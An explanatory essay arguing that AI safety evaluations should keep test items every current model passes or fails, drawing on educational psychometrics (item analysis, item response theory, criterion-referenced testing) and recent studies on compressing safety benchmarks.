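# Why safety evaluations should keep items every current model passes or fails

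## What evaluation items are used to decide

An AI safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer, government institute or independent researcher runs on an AI model to learn how it behaves or what it can do. An evaluation of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can include thousands of short tests. Running them all on every model takes time and money, so evaluators look for tests to leave out. An obvious candidate is a test that every current model passes or every current model fails, because evaluators cannot use the result to rank those models. Such a test may still be useful, depending on what else people want from the evaluation.

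### Items, marks and the table of results

An evaluation *item* is a single question, prompt or task, together with a rule for marking the result pass or fail. *Best Practice* (2026) calls these "test items". It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union work out shared testing methods. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls items "tasks". Both documents call one attempt at an item a trial, which can also be called a run.

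The marking rule can be a few lines of code, a second language model that judges the response, or a person. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) used a search for set phrases to mark the responses to one collection of harmful requests, and a language model to judge the responses to another. The choice of rule matters because it determines how reliable the marks are, and everything that follows depends on them.

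Evaluators who want to judge the items themselves, and not just the models, need results from several models at once. The models they use for this form the *panel*. Their results fit into a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where 1 stands for a pass and 0 for a fail. Here is a toy version:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
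| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each row gives a model's score, and each column shows how the panel did on one item. Items 1 and 5 are *all-pass items* because every model passed them. Item 3 is an *all-fail item*. Items 2 and 4 are *split items*, the only ones that rank the three models. Real tables have the same form but are much larger. For example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item from up to 192 models on 5,255 items.

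### Why a pass can be good news or bad

In a test of behaviour, a pass means that the model responded safely, so more passes are better. For example, if a user asks a chatbot to write a text message that appears to come from the recipient's bank and asks for a card number, the model passes by declining.

In a test of dangerous capability, a pass is a warning. For example, evaluators might give a model a copy of an online shop's software with a security hole in it and ask it to get the customer list out. A model that manages this passes the test, and the same skill would work on a real shop.

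OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports both kinds of result for one model, Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It also refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol. The perfect score is a reason for tighter controls on the model, while the higher refusal rate is somewhat reassuring.

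Evaluators can choose to score items differently. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) puts a capability test in the same kind of table as its behaviour tests. The capability test uses multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to bioweapons, and the paper scores a correct answer as unsafe, or 0. A column of zeros on that test therefore means that every model answered correctly. Under the convention used here, solving a capability task is always a pass, so the same column would be all-pass. Readers who see "all models failed" should therefore check what counted as failing. The desired response can also vary within behaviour tests, since some items contain a harmless request that looks harmful, and a model passes these by answering.

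### Four questions for one table

People use the same table of evaluation results to answer different questions. A company choosing between three models wants to know which is better. A developer about to replace a model with a new version wants to know whether the new one is worse at anything. A researcher deciding what to fix next may ask what all the models get wrong. A developer who has promised stronger safeguards above some level of dangerous skill needs to know whether any model has crossed that level.

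Spagliardi and colleagues say that only the items on which models disagree carry a useful signal for ranking. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items without any variation because such items hold no information about "differences within the model cohort". That is correct, but it applies only to comparing models. The International Network similarly warns that benchmarks which are too easy or too hard are not useful "for comparing models", and its definition of *saturation*, the state of a test that no longer separates the high scorers, also concerns only comparison. In the same document, the Network advises evaluators to settle first why they are testing, since the purpose shapes every later choice, including any rule for dropping items.

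To tell whether a model has become worse, an evaluator compares it with its own earlier version. An item that the old version passed and the new one fails is evidence of what software engineers call a *regression*, however other models did on that item. Models that are better overall can still regress in places. Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 responded to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, although on most safety prompts the model did about as well as earlier models. It also described mixed results for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 compared with the version before. Regressions are easiest to spot on items that the old version passes almost every time, because a fail then stands out. In its guide, Anthropic recommends that a suite for catching regressions have a pass rate near 100%, and notes that a suite at 100% still tracks regressions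 but gives no signal for improvement. If the competing models also pass the items in such a suite, those items are all-pass items.

Evaluation items can be used to find out what all models get wrong, and the items that every model fails are the answer. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) explains why shared failures matter, using the example of a job applicant who sends one résumé to several companies. If every company's screening software wrongly rejects the applicant, the applicant has no company left to try. The paper calls this *systemic failure*, meaning that a person is failed by every system they encounter. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) extends the idea to inputs that every deployed model gets wrong, which are the columns of zeros in the table. Users of language models are in a similar position to the applicant, since they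 can normally deal with a bad model by switching to another, but switching doesn't help when all the models share the same failure.

Evaluation items can be used to decide whether a model has crossed a set level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without further protections may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, for instance by helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how near a model is to such a level, and sets alert thresholds that the model is meant to trigger before reaching it. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. Wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is below every level would therefore allow it to be developed further and released without the protections it needs.

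On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first time it had been in that position with a model. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI compared Astra's results with those of GPT‑5.6 Sol and drew on expert assessments as well as benchmarks, but the definition does not refer to other models, so Astra would have met it even if no other language model existed. The conclusion also had consequences, since OpenAI had significantly strengthened its protections by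 the release on 3 September, according to the accompanying *Safety overview* (2026).

### A thousand items and twenty models

An invented example shows what information is lost for each question when an evaluator keeps only the split items. Suppose 20 models are each run once on 1,000 items, giving 20,000 results. All 20 models pass 600 items, all 20 fail another 100, and some pass and some fail each of the remaining 300. A filter for separation keeps only those 300, so testing each further model takes 300 runs instead of 1,000, a saving of 70%.

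Suppose model A passes 210 of the 300 split items and model B passes 180. On the full set of 1,000, A scores 600 + 210 = 810 and B scores 600 + 180 = 780. Every model in the panel gets the same 600 points from the all-pass items and none from the all-fail items, so the split items alone rank the 20 models in the same order as the full set. They also make the gap between A and B easier to see, since the scores are 70% and 60% on the split items but 81% and 78% on the full set. An evaluator who only wanted to rank these 20 models would be right to drop the other 700 items.

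Now A's developer releases a new version. A regression can appear only on items the old version passed. The old version passed 810 items, and the filter kept 210 of them. If the new version has begun to give unsafe answers to some of the 600 removed items, the short evaluation will miss them.

A researcher looking for items that all 20 models fail finds 100 in the full table and none in the short one. The short table would have none however the models behaved, because the filter removes every item that they all fail.

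At the set level, the same numbers can be treated as scores on a test of dangerous capability, where the developer raises an alarm if a model solves at least 75% of the tasks. A scores 81% on the full set, which triggers the alarm, but only 70% on the filtered set, which does not, even though its skills are the same.

For the 20 models in the panel, the developer can correct for this by adding the dropped items back in, because the results on the 600 items they all passed and the 100 they all failed are already on file. A new model, or a new version of one of the 20, has no results on those 700 items, so the developer would have to assume that it passes the 600 and fails the 100. But the developer wanted to find out whether it still passes the old items and whether it can now solve tasks that no model could solve before. The assumption can make even a ranking wrong, if the new model fails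 items that all the others pass.

When each model gets only one run, chance also affects which of the three groups an item falls into. If each of the 20 models has a 99% chance of passing an item, and the runs are independent, the chance that all 20 pass in a single round is 0.99^20, or about 82%. So an item can be labeled all-pass even though every model occasionally fails it.

### The claim and its limit

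An item that is useless for ranking models can be essential for another question. But unanimous results don't by themselves make an item good, and an evaluator who kept every such item would keep many bad ones. Anthropic's guide warns that when a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, never solves a task over many attempts, the task is usually broken. For example, the instructions may leave out something that the marking rule requires. This advice comes from people building working products, who mostly set tasks they expect a model to manage, so it may hold less well for tests deliberately designed to be too hard for current models. Still, it is a good reason to check an all-fail item before trusting it.

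Items that every model passes can be just as flawed as items that every model fails. A marking rule that searches for the words "I cannot" will pass a response that opens with those words and then gives the harmful instructions. In the table, such a rule can produce the same column of ones as 20 models that really did decline, just as an impossible task produces the same column of zeros as a real failure shared by all the models. Someone has to read the responses to tell flawed items from valid ones.

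## How educational tests choose items, and the dispute over items everyone passes

Test developers in education had to deal with items that everyone passes or fails long before AI developers did. In *item analysis*, they try out new items on a sample of students, calculate a few statistics for each item and drop the items with poor results. The classical form uses mostly averages and correlations. A later form, item response theory (IRT), fits a curve to each item. An item that every student passes gets poor results under both, but in the 1960s some educational researchers began to argue that it was a mistake to reject such items from certain tests.

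### Pass rates, discrimination and correlation

Suppose six students take six items. The last four rows of the table give the statistics for each item.

| Student | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
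| F | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pass rate | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | |
| Upper minus lower | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | |
| Variance | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | |
| Correlation with total | undefined | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0 | undefined | |

An item's *pass rate* is the share of students who pass it. Psychometricians, the specialists in this kind of measurement, often call it the item's difficulty, although a high value means an easy item.

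An item's *discrimination index* is its pass rate among the students with the highest total scores minus its pass rate among an equal number with the lowest. According to the short note *The Item Discrimination Index*, each group is usually 27% of the sample. The table has only six students, so it uses the top two, A and B, and the bottom two, E and F. A and B passed item 3 and E and F failed it, so its index is 1, the highest possible value. In a more typical example from the University of Ottawa (2022), 14 of 18 students in the upper group and 8 of 18 in the lower group answered correctly, which gives 0.33. A negative index means the weaker students did better than the stronger ones, and the university treats such an item as suspect.

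Items 1, 5 and 6 all have an index of zero. Items 1 and 6 did not divide the students, while item 5 did, but one of the two who passed it was near the top and the other near the bottom.

The *item-total correlation* uses every student instead of the two ends. For pass/fail items one way to write it is

r = (M₁ − M) / S × √(p / (1 − p))

where M₁ is the average total score of the students who passed the item, M is the average of all students, S is the standard deviation of the totals and p is the pass rate. The three students who passed item 3 averaged 3.67 points, against 3 for the whole group, and S is 0.82, so r = 0.67 / 0.82 × 1, or about 0.82.

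For item 1 the formula breaks down. The students who passed are the whole group, so M₁ − M is zero, while p / (1 − p) is one divided by zero. A correlation measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, and the results on item 1 never rise or fall. The variance of a pass/fail item is p(1 − p), which is zero whenever p is 0 or 1. Item 5's correlation of zero is a finding about these students: passing it had nothing to do with their totals. The undefined value for item 1 means only that this sample held no evidence either way. A rule such as "keep items with a correlation above 0.2" removes both. (The totals also include the item itself, which flatters every item a little. With item 5 left out of the totals, its correlation drops from 0 to −0.5.)

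An item can score poorly on the index even when some students fail it. Suppose 95 of 100 students pass an item. Even if all five who fail are among the bottom 27, the lower group's pass rate is 22/27, or 0.81, so the index cannot exceed 0.19. An item separates two students when one passes and the other fails. If 50 of the 100 pass, the item separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs. It separates 475 pairs if 95 pass, 99 if 99 pass, and none if all pass. This is why items that about half the students answer correctly spread scores the most, as an article on Edutopia explains.

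In *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory and Their Applications*, a training module for test developers, Hambleton and Jones (1993) explain that developers identify a poor item by a pass rate that is too high or too low, or by a weak correlation with the total score. They add that this holds "at least for norm-referenced tests", which compare people with one another. Even for these tests, the right pass rate depends on the purpose. A test for awarding a scholarship, for example, needs items that most of the population would find hard.

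All these statistics depend on who sat the test. Hambleton and Jones note that discrimination values are higher in a mixed group than in a uniform one. In the doctoral thesis *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Item Selection Techniques*, Cox examined how this affects the finished test by selecting the 100 most discriminating of 379 science items. The mix of item types selected differed between male and female tryout groups, and between high and low achievers. Switching between two discrimination indices made little difference. In an AI evaluation, the panel of models is the tryout group, so the thesis gives a reason to expect that changing the panel would change which items are kept.

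### Ability, difficulty and information

A student's score depends on the test as well as on the student. Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, pointed out that the same group can look incompetent on one test and highly competent on another, even when both measure the same ability. Lord wanted a measure of ability that would stay the same when the items changed. The solution was to treat ability as a hidden quantity and to give each item an S-shaped curve that links ability to the chance of a correct answer. Lord derived the curve from the normal distribution, and Allen Birnbaum later introduced a logistic version. With two numbers for each item, it reads

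P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that the test-taker passes, θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, P is one half. Discrimination sets how steep the curve is at that point. If a is 1, increasing θ from half a unit below b to half a unit above it raises P from 38% to 62%. If a is 3, the same increase raises P from 18% to 82%. For multiple-choice tests, developers often add another number to allow for lucky guesses. In an AI safety test, θ would stand for a model's tendency to respond safely.

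The model also shows how much one answer reveals about θ. An answer is revealing if the chance of a pass changes quickly with ability, and less so if luck plays a large part in the result. Statisticians therefore define the *information* in an answer as the square of the curve's slope divided by the variance of the result. The slope of the logistic curve is aP(1 − P) and the variance is P(1 − P), so

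information = [aP(1 − P)]² / [P(1 − P)] = a²P(1 − P)

This is greatest when P is one half and shrinks towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1. For an item with a = 1, the values are as follows.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a pass | Information | Items needed to equal one well-matched item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 101 |

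Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Twenty-five well-matched items give a total of 6.25 and a standard error of 0.4. Twenty-five items that are four units too easy give a total of 0.44 and a standard error of 1.5, which is too imprecise for most purposes.

The information an item gives also depends on the ability of the person who takes it. An item that gives almost no information about a test-taker four units above its difficulty gives the most information it can about a test-taker at its difficulty. Hambleton and Jones therefore advise developers to decide first which range of ability they want to measure precisely, and then to add items until the information in that range is high enough. For a class tested before and after a course, they recommend easier items on the first test and harder items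 on the second. By the same logic, a tester who worries that ability may have fallen needs items that used to be too easy.

The difficulty of a unanimous item is also hard to estimate with this model. Software normally picks the values of a and b that make the observed results most likely. Suppose 20 test-takers, all with ability 0, pass an item, and take a to be 1. The chance of 20 passes would be 8% if b were −2, 70% at −4, 95% at −6 and 99.3% at −8. The chance keeps rising as b falls but never reaches 100%, so the estimate goes to minus infinity. For an item that everyone fails, it goes to plus infinity. The results don't determine the discrimination either, because a steep curve and a shallow one both predict 20 passes if their difficulties are far enough below the test-takers' ability. An analyst can get a finite estimate by assuming that some difficulties are more plausible than others,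 but how extreme the estimate is then depends on that assumption.

The 20 passes still show that the item is easy for this group, though not how easy. If its difficulty, b, were above about −1.8, the chance of 20 passes in a row would be less than 5%.

One attraction of IRT is that, when the model fits, an item's difficulty and discrimination do not depend on which group took the test. Hambleton and Jones say this requires a large and varied sample, generally of more than 500 people. A larger sample doesn't help with an item that everyone in the sample still passes. Panels of AI models are also much smaller, and even the large one that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled had at most 192 models.

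### Glaser's distinction

The objection to dropping items that everyone passes or fails came from people who taught. Robert Glaser, a psychologist, had tested trainees for bomber crews during the Second World War, as W. James Popham recounts in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an essay for ASCD, an association of educators. The military compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, which worked well because there were many applicants for few places. In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students must get each small step right before moving on. Course developers revised the materials until nearly every student learned what the course was meant to teach. Nearly every student then scored close to 100%, so comparing their scores was no longer useful.

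*Norm-referenced* measurement compares a student with other students. In 1963 Glaser proposed *criterion-referenced* measurement, which compares the student with a described skill or body of knowledge. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, quotes Glaser's definition of such measures as ones that "depend on an absolute standard of quality". Popham illustrates the difference with a list of 250 hard words. A student who can spell 90% of them has mastered 90% of the list regardless of who else took the test, but could be at the 98th percentile or the 30th depending on the comparison group.

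Glaser's article did not make entirely clear whether the criterion was a minimum level of performance or the content of a test, meaning the behaviour it should cover. Livingston shows that Glaser spoke of both and that later researchers stressed one or the other. Popham reports that by the end of the 1970s most specialists used the term to mean the content. An AI developer can use both meanings, since a dangerous-capability threshold is a level and a list of safe behaviours that a new version must keep is a body of content.

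### The argument that spread is unnecessary

W. James Popham and T. R. Husek discussed item analysis in *Implications of criterion-referenced measurement* (1969), arguing that a test that measures students against a set standard does not need their scores to vary. The score gets its meaning from the link between the items and the content, which is the same whether one student passes or all of them do. Livingston credits them with observing that much of the traditional theory worked poorly on this new kind of test.

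Reliability is a good example of what went wrong, because a test can look worthless by this measure and still show almost perfectly whether students meet a standard. Classical theory treats a score as the sum of a true score and an error, and defines reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. Suppose 30 students take a 20-item test after a good course, and each has a 95% chance of passing each item. All of them have the same true score, 19 out of 20, so none of the variance comes from true scores and the reliability is zero. Yet if the standard is 14 out of 20, each student has only about 3 chances in 100,000 of wrongly scoring below it.

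About four of the 20 items will be unanimous by chance, since 0.95^30 is 21%. A developer who drops items without variance will remove them, although they are no different from the other 16.

Dropping items also changes what a percentage means, as in the earlier example of the alarm set at 75%. If every student can spell 100 of Popham's 250 words, a student who knows 225 just meets a 90% standard on the full list. Once the tester drops those 100 words, the same student gets only 125 out of 150, or 83%.

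Hambleton and Novick (1972), in *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, distinguished the two kinds of test by the decisions they are used for. A norm-referenced test is used to fill a fixed number of places, while a criterion-referenced test has no quota, so everyone may pass. They accepted that a tester can use either kind for the other purpose, but thought neither use would be "particularly satisfactory". A test built for ranking probably leaves out some of what a course was meant to teach, or covers it with only a few items, and a test of a set standard produces scores too close together to rank people well.

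Popham later insisted that "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" describe ways of interpreting a score, not tests themselves. A school district can use the same results to report how much of a skill each student has mastered and how each student compares with others. But this works only if the developer has kept the items that everyone passes or fails, so it is safer to collect results on every item and leave items out later, when computing a ranking.

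### Woodson's reply

M. I. Charles Woodson disagreed with the claim that variance does not matter. In the abstract of *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Woodson concedes that an item or a whole test may show no variance in a particular sample, but considers it a mistake to judge the item by that sample. Woodson argues that both the items and the test must vary in the population for which the test was designed.

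Suppose a spelling test awards a mark for copying a word printed on the page. Students get the mark whether or not they have learned to spell, so passing is no evidence of learning, even though the item fits the description "can write the word correctly". If every possible test-taker of interest would get the same result on an item, the tester could record that result without testing anyone.

Woodson's companion paper, *Classical Test Theory and Criterion-Referenced Scales*, deals with whom to test when trying out items. Developers usually use a random sample from some population. Very weak and very strong people are rare in such a sample, so the statistics are least accurate at the extremes. For a test of a set standard, Woodson asks for a sample that represents the whole *range of interest*, meaning the range of skill levels the tester cares about. According to Woodson, the classical statistics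 work for these tests too with such a sample.

If 30 students who have not taken the course join the class of 30, and each has a 20% chance of passing each item, their true score is 4 out of 20, compared with 19 for the students who took it. The variance of the true scores is now 56.25 and the average error variance is about 2.1, so the reliability rises from zero to 56.25 / 58.3, or 0.96, even though the test is the same. An item passed by all 30 taught students and about six of the untaught students now has a pass rate of 60% and a variance of 0.24, close to the maximum.

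The two sides are compatible up to this point. Popham and Husek defended tests that show no spread in scores among the people who take them, typically a class that has just learned the material. Woodson wanted spread among all the people the test might have to tell apart, including those who have not learned the material. A good test of a well-taught skill has both properties. Dropping an item because everyone in one successful class passed it is a mistake by either standard.

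Woodson's condition excludes an item that covers something on the list but that nobody in the whole range of interest would fail. Popham and Husek's reasoning supports keeping it, because the list is the standard and the item is on the list. The tester learns nothing about any individual from such an item, but still needs it to report the percentage of the list that a student has mastered, as the example with the 100 easy words shows. The tester could stop giving those 100 words and credit everyone with them, provided that nobody would fail them now or later.

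In *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, Linn (1980) argues that whether a test represents its content depends on the items and can be judged without looking at anyone's responses. A unanimous result is therefore no reason to think that an item covers the wrong thing. But Linn also argues that good coverage is seldom enough. Going from the report that a student answered 75% of the items on a test to the claim that the student can answer 75% of the items in the field is an inference, and it needs further evidence, such as evidence that time pressure did not distort the results. Applied to an item that everyone passes, Linn's argument means that the tester needs one reason to believe the item belongs in the test and a separate reason to believe that passing it shows the skill. Finding that people who lack the skill fail the item would be a reason to believe that passing it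 shows the skill.

The same demand is reasonable for AI. A panel of current leading models is a sample, and often a narrow one. For a test of regressions, the range of interest includes a future version that has lost some safe behaviour, even if no such model exists yet. Woodson's condition requires some reason to think that a model without the behaviour would fail the item, but no model in the panel has to fail it. Evaluators might get that reason from older models or from models they have weakened on purpose. For an item that every model fails, they need some reason to think that a safer model, or a more capable one in a capability test, would pass.

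### Before and after teaching

Richard Cox, whose thesis had shown how much the tryout group matters, and Julie Vargas had already put forward a statistic in 1966 that brings the untaught students in. Their index compares the same item before and after teaching:

D = pass rate after teaching − pass rate before teaching

The upper-minus-lower index measures differences between students at one time, whereas this one measures change over time. The two indexes can lead to opposite choices, as four invented items from an arithmetic course show.

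| Item | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | After minus before | Upper minus lower, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two fractions | 20% | 100% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Solve a number puzzle | 50% | 55% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Count to ten | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Solve a differential equation | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

A developer who wants to rank the students, and tries the items out only after the course, will keep the puzzle and drop the fractions item. One who wants to know what the students learned will keep the fractions item and drop the puzzle, since the course barely changed how students did on it. The index therefore gives a reason to keep an item that everyone now passes if some relevant group used to fail it. It gives no reason to keep the counting-to-ten item, although a teacher who feared that students might forget how to count would still want it.

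Wim van der Linden's *A Latent Trait Look at Pretest-Posttest Validation* (1981) calls this method the prototype of item analysis for tests that measure students against a set standard, but lists serious faults in it. The developer has to give the test twice. The result depends on the particular students, because a class that already knows half the material has less room to improve. The index is a single figure, so it doesn't show the level of ability at which the item separates people. Choosing the items with the biggest gains also tends to push up the scores after teaching, which van der Linden considers a meaningless goal. He proposes using the item's IRT information at the pass mark instead.

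These objections count against using the index as a precise measure of quality. They matter less when the comparison is used only to find out whether an item that everyone now passes was ever hard for anyone. A much lower pass rate among untaught students helps answer that question, even if the exact size of the gap depends on the class.

### Why well-taught topics can disappear from a test

Three decades after his article with Husek, Popham returned to the subject in *Why Standardized Tests Don't Measure Educational Quality* (1999), when many American communities were judging schools by their scores on national achievement tests. He objected that publishers built those tests to compare students. To spread out the scores, they remove items that most students answer correctly. *Measures and Mismeasures*, the introduction to the same issue of ASCD's magazine, singles out this point as his warning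 to educators. Students tend to do well on the topics that teachers consider important and teach thoroughly, so the better a topic is taught, the more likely its items are to be removed.

Replacing items that most students pass can greatly change a school's results. Suppose a test has 40 items, ten of them about fractions, and half the students pass each item. Schools improve their teaching of fractions until 95% of students pass those ten, which raises the average score from 50% to 61%. The publisher then replaces the ten items, because they no longer spread out the scores, with new ones that half the students pass. The average returns to 50% and no longer shows the improvement, even though the students can still add fractions.

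The items that replace the lost ones matter too. An opinion piece in Education Week (1999) blames the "unrelenting quest for score variance" for items that favour children with wealthy families or high inherited aptitude. Edutopia explains that family income varies widely and changes slowly, so an item that depends on it will keep dividing students year after year, whatever their teachers do. An item can therefore discriminate well and still measure something that nobody meant to test.

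It is harder to say how often this happens, because publishers do not choose items by statistics alone. Hambleton and Jones expect developers to check that the test still covers the intended content as they select items, and a publisher who has promised ten items on fractions will look for ten harder ones before dropping the topic. The new test then still covers fractions, but it may not measure the same skill. If the harder items involve longer sums or trickier wording, a student who has mastered ordinary fractions may fail them, and the test will no longer show whether students can do what the old items tested.

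## How AI evaluations choose items by the results of current models

A *benchmark* is a fixed collection of items that many developers run so that they can compare scores. AI researchers analyse benchmark items much as test publishers analyse school tests, with models in place of students, but they do it mainly to save money. A developer may want to run every intermediate version of a model on dozens of benchmarks and must pay for each response, so researchers look for a small set of items that gives nearly the same result as the whole benchmark. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, reviewed 119 papers on this problem, which they call benchmark compression, and found that the field has grown rapidly since 2024. Developers also build harder benchmarks from questions that current models get wrong.

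### From a full table to a short test

Compressing a benchmark usually starts with a complete table of results, so someone first has to run a panel of models on the whole benchmark. Spagliardi and colleagues took results for four safety benchmarks from HELM Safety, a public collection, and spent about $100 running 29 models on two more. They note that the method is worthwhile when many later models will be run on the short test, and that for a single evaluation, running the full benchmark may be simpler.

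The researchers then turn the marks into ones and zeros. Some benchmarks grade responses on a scale of severity, and Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if it got the highest safety grade. This conversion can make the results on an item unanimous even when the models behaved differently. If half the models respond slightly unsafely and the other half very unsafely, the item's column contains only zeros.

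Next, they drop the items without variation. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose variance across models is 0.01 or less. At their panel sizes, this removes only items that every model passes or every model fails. Their largest panel has 82 models, and if one of them fails an item, the variance is 1/82 × 81/82, or 0.012. With 99 or more models, the same cut-off would also remove an item that a single model failed, even though that model's developer may need to see it.

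Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models got the same mark and items with no usable answers. This cut their collection by only 3.6%, from 5,255 items to 5,067. Their panel was large and ranged from small open models to commercial ones, so at least one model differed from the rest on almost every item. When they later restricted the analysis to the 134 models with complete marks, 5,055 items still varied. The other 12 had varied only because of models no longer in the panel. A developer who compares ten leading models would probably find far more unanimous items.

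The researchers fit an IRT model to the remaining items. Its estimates of difficulty and discrimination are unreliable when the panel is small. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their panel in half, fitted the IRT model to each half and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. The figures rose to 68% and 76% when they added assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards moderate values.

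Evaluators can rank items by information, a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the probability that a model passes it. At a given P, doubling the discrimination quadruples the information. One method that Spagliardi and colleagues tried adds up each item's information over all the models in the panel and keeps the items with the highest totals. Another starts with an empty test and repeatedly adds the item that most reduces the total uncertainty about the models' abilities. Both produce a short test that is the same for every model.

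Adaptive testing instead chooses items for each model during the test. It starts from a guess about the model's ability, gives the item most informative at that level, updates the guess and repeats. A model that does badly gets easier items, so easy items are still of some use, but the test can draw only on items that the earlier filter kept.

This ranking rarely keeps items on which nearly all models agree. If 19 of 20 models pass an item, its variance is 0.0475, about a fifth of the maximum. The filter for variation therefore accounts for only a small part of the shortening. An evaluator who cuts 5,067 items to 25 also drops almost every item that most models pass or most models fail.

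Finally, the researchers check the short test on models that they held back when choosing the items. Spagliardi and colleagues held back ten models at a time, ranked them by the short test and by the full benchmark, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. For ten models it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 990

They looked for the smallest test whose ρ, averaged over 70 to 100 random splits, reached 0.90. That criterion allows quite large mistakes. If the short test puts the safest of the ten models in fourth place and moves the next three up by one, the squared rank differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 and ρ is 0.93, which still passes.

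### What the two safety studies saved

The table shows Spagliardi and colleagues' results for adaptive testing. The last column gives the result for the better of two methods that picked the same number of items at random.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Items in the short test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
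| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | more than 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On four of the six benchmarks, they report savings of 80% to 99.9%, or 80% to 99.8% with a fixed short test. On HarmBench, random choice did as well as the IRT methods. On SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, random choice reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had not reached it at 3,000.

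The most impressive result is on AIR-Bench, where six items per model were enough to rank ten models fairly well. AIR-Bench covers 314 narrow risk categories, so testing a model on six items leaves at least 308 categories untested. This may be acceptable for choosing the safer of two models if models that are safer in one category are also safer in the others. Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge that this might not be true, since a model can resist direct harmful requests and still be easy to manipulate in other ways.

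IRT also ranked models whose scores were almost the same. On the Anthropic benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. These differences come from the few items that some of the models still failed.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set a harder target. They wanted the short test to reproduce both the full score and the ranking, so they measured the typical error in the predicted score. They chose items using three quarters of the models, tested the result on the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. Their eight benchmarks cover harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, health questions and truthfulness. The results fell into three groups that behaved like separate abilities, and they built a fixed test of 25 items for each group.

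| Ability | Typical error, chosen items | Typical error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness in refusing | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Harm that depends on context | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Adaptive tests of about ten items predicted scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items, at 1% to 3% of the full cost. With 25 items, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50 items, random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 items instead of ten therefore often gains nothing by selecting them adaptively, and a random sample keeps the items that every model passes or fails in roughly their original proportions. However, a random sample of 50 items from a benchmark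 of 1,000 still leaves out about 95% of those items.

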